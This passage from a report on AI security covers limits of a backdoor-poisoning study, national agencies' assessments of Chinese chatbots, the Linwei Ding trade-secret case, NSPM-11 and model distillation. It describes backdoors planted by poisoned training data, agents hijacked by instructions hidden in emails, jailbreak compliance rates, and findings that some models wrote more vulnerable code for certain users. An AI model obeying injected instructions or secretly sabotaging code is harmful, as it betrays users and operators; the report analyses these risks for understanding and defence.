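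The other experiment is more worrying, because the backdoor removed a safeguard. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests unless they included the trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. Without the trigger, the model behaved normally, even when a request contained a very similar phrase. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public service.

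The study's largest model was small by the standards of frontier labs, so the last row of the table is a guess that assumes the trend continues. The researchers put the poisoned documents straight into the dataset, while a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters, and pages that end in several hundred random tokens are among the easiest to catch. More complicated behaviour, such as an AI agent stealing files in particular circumstances, might need many more examples.

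Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, and how quickly depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. Earlier research found backdoors that lasted through safety training, but either the models were small or the researchers had not planted the backdoors during pretraining. The study is therefore strong evidence that planting a backdoor takes few documents, but much weaker evidence that the backdoor would still work in a product. Stronger evidence would require testing the whole process on a large model, from a poisoned web page to a finished assistant.

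## South Korea, Taiwan, Czechia and Australia: security agencies judge foreign models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek launched a free chatbot that ran on its R1 model. It also published R1's weights, so anyone with enough computing power could run the model without using DeepSeek's service. Within weeks, security agencies in South Korea and Australia advised their governments against the chatbot, and agencies elsewhere followed.

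People who call a Chinese model unsafe may mean that the service sends users' data to China, that its answers favour the Chinese government, or that the weights contain a hidden backdoor. An investigator can check where data goes by reading the privacy policy and recording what the app transmits. Anyone can look for political slant by asking several models the same questions. Proving a backdoor exists usually requires finding its trigger, which could be any phrase or situation. The public evidence is strong for data transfers and fairly good for political slant, but no agency has shown that a Chinese model contains a deliberate backdoor.

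| Agency | Type | What it examined | Can outsiders repeat the work? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Service, South Korea | Intelligence service with a cybersecurity role | DeepSeek's service and answers | Partly, from its examples | Advice to ministries, some of which blocked the app |
| National Security Bureau, Taiwan | Intelligence agency | Five Chinese apps | Partly, using a published app standard | Advice to the public, and a ban in government agencies |
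| NÚKIB, Czechia | Civilian cyber agency | DeepSeek's apps, website and company ties | Partly, but some sources are classified | A duty on operators, and a ban in public administration |
| Department of Home Affairs, Australia | Ministry advised by intelligence agencies | Threat and risk analysis | No | A ban on government devices |
| Foreign Intelligence Service, Estonia | Intelligence service | DeepSeek's answers | Partly, from its examples | A public warning |
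| CAISI, United States | Civilian tester | Downloaded weights | Largely, though some tests are private | Published results |

### South Korea and the use of chats for training

South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) both gathers intelligence and oversees cybersecurity, according to Kim's *South Korean intel agency warns against DeepSeek privacy risks* (2025). On 3 February 2025 it urged ministries to take precautions with services like DeepSeek. Six days later it announced that the DeepSeek app recorded typing patterns that can identify a person, communicated with Chinese companies' servers, and gave advertisers unlimited access to usage data. DeepSeek also stated in its terms that it stored Korean users' data in China, where the government could request it.

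The NIS also claimed that DeepSeek used everything people typed as training data. Asia Business Daily's *NIS* reports that users had no way to opt out. If an official pasted in a draft trade proposal, a copy would be stored on a Chinese server, and a later model trained on it might reproduce parts of it for other users.

The missing function shows that DeepSeek could train on every message, but it doesn't prove that the company did. DeepSeek would probably filter chats before training on them, as developers do with other text. To prove that it trained on every message, the NIS would have needed internal records or an experiment, such as typing invented facts into the app and checking whether a later model could reproduce them.

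The findings on data collection have better support. DeepSeek's privacy policy of December 2024 disclosed that the company recorded keystrokes, though the February 2025 version did not, according to NÚKIB's *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025). South Korea's privacy regulator also investigated. DeepSeek paused downloads of its app there in mid-February while it worked with officials, according to PBS News' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025). In April the regulator found that the company had transferred users' information and prompts without consent when it launched in January. Both Chinese and American companies received personal information, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea data protection authority finds DeepSeek breached data privacy rules* (2025).

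DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters about either set of findings. When asked about the ministries that had blocked the app, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that Beijing protected data privacy and would never ask a company to collect or store data illegally (Interaksyon's *South Korea spy agency says DeepSeek ‘excessively’ collects personal data* (2025)). This assurance does not answer the NIS's concern, because China's Data Security Law lets police and state security agencies obtain the data legally.

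### Taiwan's test of five apps

Taiwan's National Security Bureau (NSB) tested five Chinese chatbot apps: DeepSeek, Alibaba's Tongyi, Baidu's Yiyan, ByteDance's Doubao and Tencent's Yuanbao. It published its findings on 16 November 2025. According to the Taipei Times (2025), the NSB acted under the National Intelligence Services Act and worked with the Justice Ministry's Investigation Bureau and the criminal police.

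The inspectors checked the apps' security against 15 indicators from a government standard for mobile apps. Tongyi failed 11 of them, Doubao and Yuanbao 10 each, Yiyan 9 and DeepSeek 8, according to Particle.news' *Taiwan’s NSB Flags Security Breaches, Pro-China Bias in Five China-Made AI Models*. Common problems included requesting the user's location, collecting screenshots, and making users accept unreasonable privacy terms. DeepSeek, the target of most of the foreign warnings, failed the fewest indicators. The inspection covered only Chinese apps, so the scores do not show whether an American chatbot would have done better.

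These scores are also weak evidence about the models. If Alibaba released a version of Tongyi that requested fewer permissions, the app could pass more of the indicators without any change to the model's weights.

The NSB separately examined what the apps wrote, and reported pro-Beijing propaganda, historical bias and disinformation. According to Focus Taiwan (2025), the NSB advised the public to be alert. The review of the apps' answers depends more on judgement than the app tests do, because the result can change with the questions chosen and who marks the answers. Taiwan's status is also the subject on which the NSB is least likely to be neutral, though that does not make its findings wrong.

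Four days later, a deputy digital minister told legislators that government agencies could not use Chinese AI apps, according to another report in Taipei Times (2025). Taiwan had already restricted DeepSeek under 2019 principles on products that endanger national cybersecurity, so the policy did not originate with the NSB's tests. The Ministry of Digital Affairs justified that restriction by citing the risk of leaks and of data crossing borders.

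### A duty in Czechia and a ban in Australia

NÚKIB, the Czech cyber agency, issued its warning about DeepSeek on 9 July 2025 under the country's Cyber Security Act. The warning covers devices with access to critical information infrastructure, essential services and other important systems. It requires the operators of those systems to rate the threat as "High", the third of four levels, when they assess their risks.

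The warning is less strict than a ban. If engineers at an electricity company use DeepSeek on their work phones, the company must record the threat as High and deal with it, but it can choose whether to block the app everywhere or only on phones that connect to its control systems. It must also take its security requirements into account when it selects suppliers. NÚKIB (2025) explained the same principle that September when it issued a broader warning about technology that sends data to China or can be managed from there. The Czech cabinet did ban DeepSeek on the day of the DeepSeek warning, but only in public administration, according to bne IntelliNews' *Czech government bans DeepSeek in public administration*.

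NÚKIB combined its own analysis with classified and unclassified information from Czech and foreign partners. Its technical findings are specific enough for other specialists to check. The iPhone app turned off a protection against sending unencrypted data, used an outdated encryption method and contained encryption keys in its code. The Android app had a flaw that let other apps show a fake login screen. Days after R1's launch, outside researchers had also found an unsecured DeepSeek database with more than a million lines of logs, including chats and secret keys. These serious faults look more like carelessness than espionage, since any criminal could exploit them.

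The agency also cited the duty under Chinese law to assist intelligence work, and a 2021 rule requiring manufacturers to report security flaws to China's industry ministry within two days. The ministry passes the reports to the MSS, so Chinese intelligence could learn of a flaw in DeepSeek's software before foreign users do.

NÚKIB's evidence of special ties between DeepSeek and the Chinese state is weaker. DeepSeek's founder attended a symposium hosted by China's premier, the company has an office in a state-backed technology district, and its parent has official high-tech status. Many successful Chinese technology companies could fit that description. NÚKIB also cited action by ten countries and territories, including South Korea, Taiwan and Australia, as a sign that the concern was objective. But governments share intelligence and read each other's warnings, so these actions are not ten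 independent confirmations.

Australia's ban on DeepSeek came earlier, on 4 February 2025. It required government bodies to remove the company's products from their systems and devices and block further use. It does not apply to private companies or the public. The Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* explains that the department's head can issue binding security directions to government bodies after considering advice from the government's technical authorities. The government had issued a similar direction about TikTok in 2023, and Home Affairs issued one about the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky later in February 2025.

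Stephanie Foster, the department's head, acted on advice from national security and intelligence agencies, according to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*. Foster cited DeepSeek's "extensive collection of data" and the risk that a foreign government could demand it without a court's approval. The government published this conclusion but not the agencies' analysis, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone in Canberra examined the model itself. Western Australia copied the ban within weeks but specified that it did not cover other AI products (WA Government (2025)). In October, Home Affairs moved towards a standing list of prohibited products, which Cyber Daily's *Home Affairs updates Protective Security Policy Framework* calls a "Deny List".

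### How far the answers are slanted

In 2025, the NIS noticed that DeepSeek's answer about the origin of kimchi depended on the language of the question. The chatbot called kimchi a Korean dish when asked in Korean and said it came from China when asked in Chinese. Reuters got the same results. A model could learn both views from Korean and Chinese writing about kimchi, without anyone programming the difference.

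In 2026 Estonia's foreign intelligence service published a more detailed test in its annual security report. When the service asked DeepSeek about Russia's attack on Ukraine, about 80% of the answer consisted of official Chinese positions, although the question had not mentioned China. DeepSeek described the killings in the Ukrainian town of Bucha in general terms but would not answer the question of whether Russia had committed crimes there. It also mentioned no Estonian criticism of China, while Western systems gave recent examples.

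The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's chapter *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions* prints several answers at length, so readers can judge them. It does not give the number of questions or how often the service repeated them, which matters because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. The service also reads too much into some replies. When DeepSeek wrote "we believe" while giving China's position, the service concluded that the model was copying text from official statements. But a model trained on many such statements could produce the same wording without copying any of them.

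Independent tests support the broader finding. Reporters Without Borders tested DeepSeek, Ernie (another name for Yiyan) and Qwen (Alibaba's model family), and concluded in *Controlling information in the age of AI* that propaganda shaped their answers. According to a summary by CEPA, a Washington think tank, the non-profit Policy Genome asked six models seven questions about the war in Ukraine. DeepSeek's English and Ukrainian answers were largely accurate, but several of its Russian ones endorsed Kremlin positions or added misleading details.

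The American centre CAISI measured the slant more systematically. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic, using 19 sets of tests in subjects from mathematics to security. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that, on one set of questions, DeepSeek's V3.1 agreed with misleading Communist Party claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. The difference is clear, particularly in Chinese, but most of V3.1's answers did not repeat the claims, even though the questions were chosen to bring them out.

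CAISI found a similar gap between languages in a later Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. These figures come from a larger set of questions, so NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* cautions against comparing them directly with the earlier ones.

CAISI named the model versions it tested and the American models it compared them with in more detail than the NIS or the Estonian service did. But CAISI is not neutral. Its evaluation followed a presidential plan to study Chinese AI, and the announcement quoted the commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". Even so, CAISI also publishes results that favour Chinese developers. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek cost more to use than a comparable American model, but by May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026)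 had reported that the newer V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American rival on five of seven tests.

### The search for a backdoor

In 2025, CAISI tested whether attackers could hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents read, such as an email telling an agent to forward the user's passwords. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents using leading American models. The same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models.

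Neither result is evidence of a backdoor. A hijacked agent follows the instructions of whoever wrote the email, and its developer may only have neglected security training. Hartford, an AI developer, argued in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that CAISI's evaluation contained no evidence of backdoors, spyware or stolen data. That is correct, but CAISI's published findings did not allege any of those things. The evaluation cannot establish Hartford's wider accusation that the government was using lies to sabotage open research. Chinese developers can also fix the weakness that allows hijacking. In July 2026 CAISI found that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai (NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026)).

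Two studies by American companies found behavior closer to a hidden trigger. CrowdStrike, a security firm, found that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when the request mentioned topics sensitive to the Communist Party, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. If 20 in every 100 programs normally had such flaws, a 50% increase would make it 30. In 2026 the government contractor Booz Allen Hamilton reported that several Chinese models, including V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5, wrote significantly more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the American government (OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026)).

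Sabotage could produce this pattern, but so could a side effect of training. A model that has learned to avoid a subject may work badly whenever the subject comes up, even in an unrelated programming task. To separate the two explanations, researchers could repeat identical tasks while changing only the user's employer, including other governments among the employers, and run the same tests on American models. They could also check whether the same exploitable hole keeps appearing for American officials, which would make deliberate sabotage more likely than assorted mistakes would.

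A clean test result would not rule out a backdoor either, because testers can only try triggers they have thought of. Just Security noted in 2025 that a model could insert subtle flaws only for certain organisations, yet its 2026 article lists backdoors among the properties that standard tests can measure.

CAISI's remit includes looking for backdoors, but its 2026 assessments of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 concentrated on capabilities, cost, safeguards and hijacking. Its joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 with the UK AI Security Institute covered only cyber capabilities, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). American accusations that DeepSeek and others copied American models are a separate matter, because whether a model was copied doesn't show whether it has a backdoor.

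### Running the model locally

DeepSeek's app sends each user's message to the company's servers, where the model computes an answer. A hospital that downloads the model's weights can run the model on its own machines, so DeepSeek never receives the message. The weights are numbers and cannot send data by themselves, but the hospital still needs trustworthy software to run them and must check that no other program sends the messages elsewhere.

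The political slant remains because training built it into the weights. CAISI ran its 2025 tests on downloaded copies, so filters on DeepSeek's servers cannot explain the results. A backdoor would also remain, since the hospital would be running the same weights as everyone else. If the model could browse the web or send email, a backdoor might let it leak data from the hospital's network.

NÚKIB exempted locally run DeepSeek models from its warning if they cannot communicate with the company's servers and their entire source code is public. The exemption makes sense for a warning about data, and NÚKIB wrote that it mentioned censorship only as additional context. But requiring public source code does little to rule out a backdoor. The code that runs a model may be short and harmless, while the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody can read the way they read code.

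Further training can reduce the slant, but the evidence on how well it works is mixed. CEPA reports that a study funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency tested models from ten companies, including some that had built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of Chinese government guidance. In July 2026, researchers at the American company CTGT distilled a new model from a DeepSeek one. The new model said that evidence showed China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities", according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. A developer can check for this kind of improvement by asking the old and new models the same questions, but does not know which questions would reveal a backdoor.

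## American counterintelligence inside the labs: theft cases, vetting and data centres

The FBI investigates the theft of AI secrets in the United States. In one of its best-documented cases, Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, copied confidential files from Google. He took designs for the computers that train AI models, not model weights. A jury convicted him of theft and economic espionage, but the judge later threw out the espionage convictions. In June 2026 President Trump ordered other agencies to help AI companies prevent thefts, partly by helping to vet their staff.

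### What Ding took and how Google found out

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. They described Google's own AI chips, its custom network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. A competitor could use these files to build a better system for training its own model, but could not run Google's Gemini model from them.

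Ding had permission to see the files. He copied their contents into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection by Google's monitoring system. Weeks after he started copying the files, a young Chinese company called Rongshu offered him a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had also founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, which planned to make software for managing AI supercomputers. A Zhisuan document he shared with colleagues said of Google's platform, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

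In December 2023, Google detected Ding uploading more files during a trip to China. He told a company investigator that he wanted the files as a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He kept his network access for another three weeks. On 29 December Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing five weeks earlier. It then cut off his access, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Security footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office door while he was in China.

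The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing. By then Google had questioned him, found the uploads and collected his laptop. The FBI used search warrants to seize his own devices and, a week later, the contents of his personal accounts. In the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the head of the FBI's San Francisco office credited the partnership with Google.

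This order of events is probably common, because the company holds the records of who copied what, and the FBI needs evidence of a crime before a judge will approve a search. The FBI therefore depends on the company's own security. Google had guards, cameras, two-factor logins and automatic limits on staff who travelled to China, but took 19 months to discover the first uploads. A smaller lab might never have noticed them.

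Information counts as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret, which is why the indictment describes Google's precautions at length. If a start-up left its training code in a folder that anyone could open, prosecutors might have no case against an employee who took it.

### A theft without a proven link to Beijing

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of trade-secret theft. In February 2025 they raised this to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage (Department of Justice, *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*). Each count of trade-secret theft carries up to 10 years in prison. Each count of economic espionage carries up to 15, but prosecutors must also prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls.

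Ding was tried in San Francisco in January 2026. His lawyers argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets and that being a bad employee was not a crime, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The jury took three hours to convict him on all 14 counts. An FBI counterintelligence official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

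That distinction lasted less than seven months, because on 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts, though he left the theft convictions in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria had earlier ruled that economic espionage does not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, as Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors therefore did not have to show that Ding worked for Chinese intelligence, but they failed to prove even the weaker claim that he meant to help the Chinese state.

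Part of their difficulty was that the main evidence of Ding's interest in the Chinese government came from late 2023, but he had made most of the uploads by May of that year. In November he circulated slides that cited China's AI policies, and in December he applied to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai. An internal Zhisuan memo from December proposed selling services to state-controlled bodies. At a hearing, Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to find that Ding had meant to benefit a Chinese state body in spring 2023 (Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*).

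Even for late 2023, Chhabria thought the evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He also found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. This distinction matters for AI cases because many Chinese technology companies hope to sell to the state. If that hope were enough, prosecutors could treat almost any theft for a Chinese start-up as espionage.

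On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay a fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution. The fine was $2,500 according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026), but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). By October he was appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

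The damage from the theft is hard to assess. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* observed that the material was "still gone" whichever law applied. But Ding argued in court that he never managed to disclose any secrets, and the FBI seized his devices before he could leave for China. The FBI may therefore have prevented the files from being used, even though it acted too late to prevent the theft.

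### Sanctions and other cases

The American government could punish Ding's backers without winning the espionage case. On 19 October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four entities connected to MiraclePlus, the Chinese start-up programme that had accepted Zhisuan. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Americans may no longer invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds.

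The department used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which covers foreigners who take part in, support or benefit from a significant theft of American trade secrets. The law requires no link to a foreign government, and officials can apply it without persuading a jury. MiraclePlus also invests in other technology start-ups, so the sanctions may make it harder for companies with no connection to Ding to raise American money.

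The department had first used the law in February 2026, against a Russian, Sergey Zelenyuk, and two companies over trade secrets stolen from an American firm (King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026)). Zelenyuk's company, Operation Zero, deals in software flaws that hackers can exploit, not in AI.

In another trade-secret case, Chenguang Gong, an engineer in California, received a much longer sentence than Ding, 46 months after pleading guilty to a single count, according to the Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced*. He had transferred more than 3,600 files, including technology for detecting missile launches. Gong's case did not involve AI, but it suggests that courts may treat secrets developed for the military more severely than commercial ones, even those valuable to a foreign state. The American government has also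 pursued people accused of smuggling AI chips and servers, but those are export-control cases and do not involve a lab's own secrets.

### From National Security Memorandum 25 to NSPM-11

A president can direct intelligence agencies through a national security memorandum, which binds the government but not private companies. President Biden signed one on AI, National Security Memorandum 25, in October 2024. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* classifies it as applying mainly to the government. In the memorandum, Biden told the White House and the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the American intelligence agencies, to check whether their priorities covered foreign spying on the AI industry. He also gave the agencies 180 days to identify critical points in the AI supply chain, such as chip production, and list the most likely ways foreigners could disrupt or compromise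 them.

Trump replaced this policy on 5 June 2026 with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*. The accompanying White House announcement, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, criticised the Biden memorandum for burdening the use of AI with "ideological mandates". The public text of the new memorandum has no order like Biden's to map the supply chain, although a classified annex was due in September.

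Section 4(c) is the part that matters most to the labs. It gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced American AI, including against malicious distillation. NSA was to work through its AI Security Center. The section lists six kinds of help, which the Ding case can be used to test:

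| Help offered | What it could involve | Would it have helped against Ding? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | An agency warns a lab about a spy, hacker or foreign company | Yes, if the agency had learned of Zhisuan before Google did |
| Joint red-team exercises | Officials and company staff attack the lab's systems to find weak points | Perhaps, if they had tried copying files through a notes app |
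| Personnel vetting | Agencies help a company check applicants or staff | Probably not in 2019, three years before the thefts |
| Joint security research | Agencies and companies do work that companies cannot do alone | Unclear |
| Data-centre security | Stronger physical and network defences | No, because he copied files he could open on his laptop |
| Support like that for defence contractors | Technical services such as scans for weaknesses | Probably not, for the same reason |

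Data centre security and contractor-style support can still be useful despite these results, because Ding was an insider who took documents. A foreign service that wanted to copy a model's weights or tamper with a training run might try to break into the data centre or its network, and better defences would then matter a great deal. But the memorandum sets no budget for these measures and makes all its tasks depend on available funds, so a lab that asked for a government-standard data centre might receive advice on how to build one and have to pay for it.

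Section 4(c) does not name the FBI, although Trump addressed the memorandum to its director among others. The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the FBI's intelligence work, so the FBI could still take part. But the section gives the FBI no task of its own, even though it has the most experience of prosecuting insiders, while it does give one to NSA, which mainly deals with signals and networks.

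The word "willing" means that a lab can refuse without breaking any rule. The pressure to accept depends on how much business the lab does with the government. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their products on classified networks. Another part of NSPM-11 orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, such as by keeping the ability to switch off an AI system that the military relies on. Refusing help with security is not listed as such a violation, but a company with a large Pentagon contract may not want to risk angering the government.

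Three other sections support the partnerships less directly. One of them, Section 4(e), directs the intelligence agencies to prioritise collecting and analysing information about foreign AI, and the State Department to plan how to share the findings with allies. This could help a lab learn which of its methods a rival already has. It also means American agencies are to gather other countries' AI secrets while protecting American ones, much as the MSS does for China.

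Section 5(e) required a joint strategy within 120 days, with basic security practices for AI in the government's national security agencies. Section 5(f) required standard methods for testing AI for national security, including high-security systems, by the same deadline. Neither section binds private labs, except perhaps through Pentagon contracts.

### What the agencies had delivered

The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026, but little of the result is public. Officials must review the strategy and the testing methods before publication, and may keep the methods classified. The memorandum does not require agencies to publish a list of partner companies. People outside the government therefore cannot tell whether the agencies missed the deadline or did the work in secret.

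The public evidence that agencies are helping to protect the labs is indirect. The Next Web reported that by August the White House had promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as part of its response to distillation. The NSA's October advice on handling AI incidents was general guidance available to anyone. Neither step shows that an agency has vetted a lab's staff or improved the defences of a particular data centre. A lab's statement about the help it had received would be better evidence, as would a report to Congress giving the number of companies involved and the services they used.

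### What the labs do and what they have asked for

Most of the precautions at Google that the indictment describes were typical of large technology companies. Only staff whose work required it could open the most sensitive files. An alarm went off if somebody's badge opened a door in one place while their account logged in from another. In principle, this alarm could have exposed the colleague who scanned Ding's badge in the United States while Ding was in China, but prosecutors did not say what first alerted Google.

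In May 2025, Anthropic announced stricter protection for model weights, including a second person's approval for certain kinds of access and limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. The data limits work because weights are large. If a model takes up 1,000 gigabytes and a thief can send out only 10 gigabytes a day without setting off an alarm, copying all of it takes 100 days, which gives the security team time to notice. Data limits would not have stopped Ding, since 2,000 pages of documents can fit in a few megabytes. Anthropic also said that the new protections were not meant to stop a state programme aimed specifically at the company.

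Some of the help in NSPM-11 resembles what Anthropic requested in a March 2025 submission to the White House. The company asked for secure channels through which labs and intelligence agencies could share threat information, faster security clearances for industry staff, and new security standards for AI data centres. It also wanted the agencies to make foreign AI a higher priority, as section 4(e) now does. Besides better security, a large lab may gain commercially if the resulting standards suit large companies better than small ones.

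### What vetting could mean for a private lab

NSPM-11 offers help with "personnel vetting" but does not define the term. In the mildest version, an agency would teach a lab's security staff to recognise warning signs, such as an employee's undisclosed second job. In a stronger version, the lab would send names to an agency, which would check them against its secret files and reply with a warning or an all-clear. In the strongest version, the lab would ask staff in sensitive jobs to obtain a government security clearance.

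These options differ in who decides whom to hire. With training or a name check, the company still formally decides, although few managers would ignore a warning from an intelligence agency. With a clearance, the government decides, using published guidelines that cover foreign ties, debts, criminal conduct and other matters. Normally only American citizens can obtain a clearance, so requiring one would exclude the many foreign citizens who work as researchers at American labs.

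The right to appeal also varies. A contractor's employee who loses a clearance can usually learn the reasons, as far as secrecy allows, and ask for a hearing, but courts rarely overrule the decision. When a commercial firm runs the background check, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the employer to give applicants a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it, so that they can correct mistakes. A private warning from an intelligence agency would probably fall outside that law, so applicants might never learn that the agency had confused them with someone of the same name.

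Even a good test would flag mostly innocent people, because spies are rare. Suppose a lab has 2,000 employees, two of whom are spies, and a check correctly flags 90% of spies and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It would flag about 42 people, 40 of them innocent. The lab could investigate all 42 discreetly and clear most of them. If it instead moved them all off important projects, it would reassign about 20 innocent employees for every spy it stopped. A real check could be more or less accurate, but a high proportion of the people it flagged would be innocent whenever spies were rare.

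Employment law limits what a lab can do with such warnings. The Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate by race or national origin, so a lab could not lawfully reject everyone born in China. The act has an exception for jobs that a statute or presidential order makes subject to a security requirement, but NSPM-11 makes vetting voluntary and imposes no such requirement on labs. The exception would be more likely to apply to a lab with classified contracts.

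American immigration law generally prevents employers from rejecting citizens, refugees and many permanent residents because of their citizenship or immigration status, but it does not give the same protection to people on temporary work visas, who include many AI researchers. Under export controls, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. A company may therefore need a licence before a foreign employee can see certain chip designs, but it can break the law by checking workers' citizenship too broadly. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the Justice Department's claims that its export-control checks discriminated against non-citizen workers.

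Vetting at hiring would also miss people who change later. Nothing in the indictment suggests that Ding planned a theft when he joined Google in 2019. Repeated checks during employment might have uncovered his Chinese companies, but they would involve watching the travel, finances and contacts of thousands of innocent employees. Google acted quickly once it heard about the investor conference. Its employment agreement already banned outside work that competed with its business, and enforcing that ban more actively might have exposed Ding sooner, without help from an intelligence agency.

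### Civil liberties objections

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group in Washington, objected to NSPM-11 within days in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), arguing that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law while speeding up the use of AI in intelligence and military work. That criticism is mainly about the government's own use of AI, but it also applies to the vetting of lab staff. The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance using AI but states that it creates no rights enforceable in court. A researcher who lost a job after a secret warning could not sue under it and would have to rely on ordinary employment law, perhaps without knowing that the warning existed.

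The Ding case also raised the question of whether the authorities treat Chinese suspects differently. According to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, Chhabria said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country. But he let the charges go ahead, and later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. A defendant can put such complaints to a judge, who hears both sides and gives reasons in public, but Section 4(c) provides no comparable procedure for an employee who suspects that vetting has singled them out because of where they were born.

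## The 2026 US advisory accusing Chinese companies of copying American models

In a joint cybersecurity advisory on 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of training their AI models on answers taken from American ones. The companies allegedly only had to open accounts and ask questions, whereas Linwei Ding needed a job at Google to get its files. The agencies normally issue this kind of advisory about hackers. It imposes no penalty on the Chinese companies, and American labs don't have to follow its advice.

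### How one model's answers train another

LawAI, a legal research institute, explains that in traditional distillation a "student" model learned from the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gave to each possible output. Asked for the capital of Australia, for example, a teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and other cities 2%. The student learns more from those probabilities than from the word "Canberra" alone. Customers of a commercial chatbot normally see only the text, so people who distil someone else's model mostly collect written answers.

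A developer that wants its model to write better code could send 100,000 programming problems to a stronger model and get back answers averaging 1,000 tokens, or 100 million tokens in total. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, the answers would cost $1,500. If human programmers charged $50 an hour and took an hour per problem, the same number of answers would cost $5 million. The developer would then run every program the stronger model wrote. If 30,000 failed, it would discard them and fine-tune its own model on the other 70,000. Each adjustment would make its model slightly more likely to write what the stronger model wrote.

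The teacher model can also grade the student model's answers during fine-tuning. The teacher's step-by-step reasoning is especially valuable because it shows the student how to reach an answer, so American labs often hide that reasoning from customers.

The 100 million tokens in the example are less than 0.001% of the 11 trillion a large model may need for pretraining. Distillation therefore mainly replaces the expensive examples used in fine-tuning. The developer still needs a pretrained model, chips and engineers.

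### What the agencies alleged

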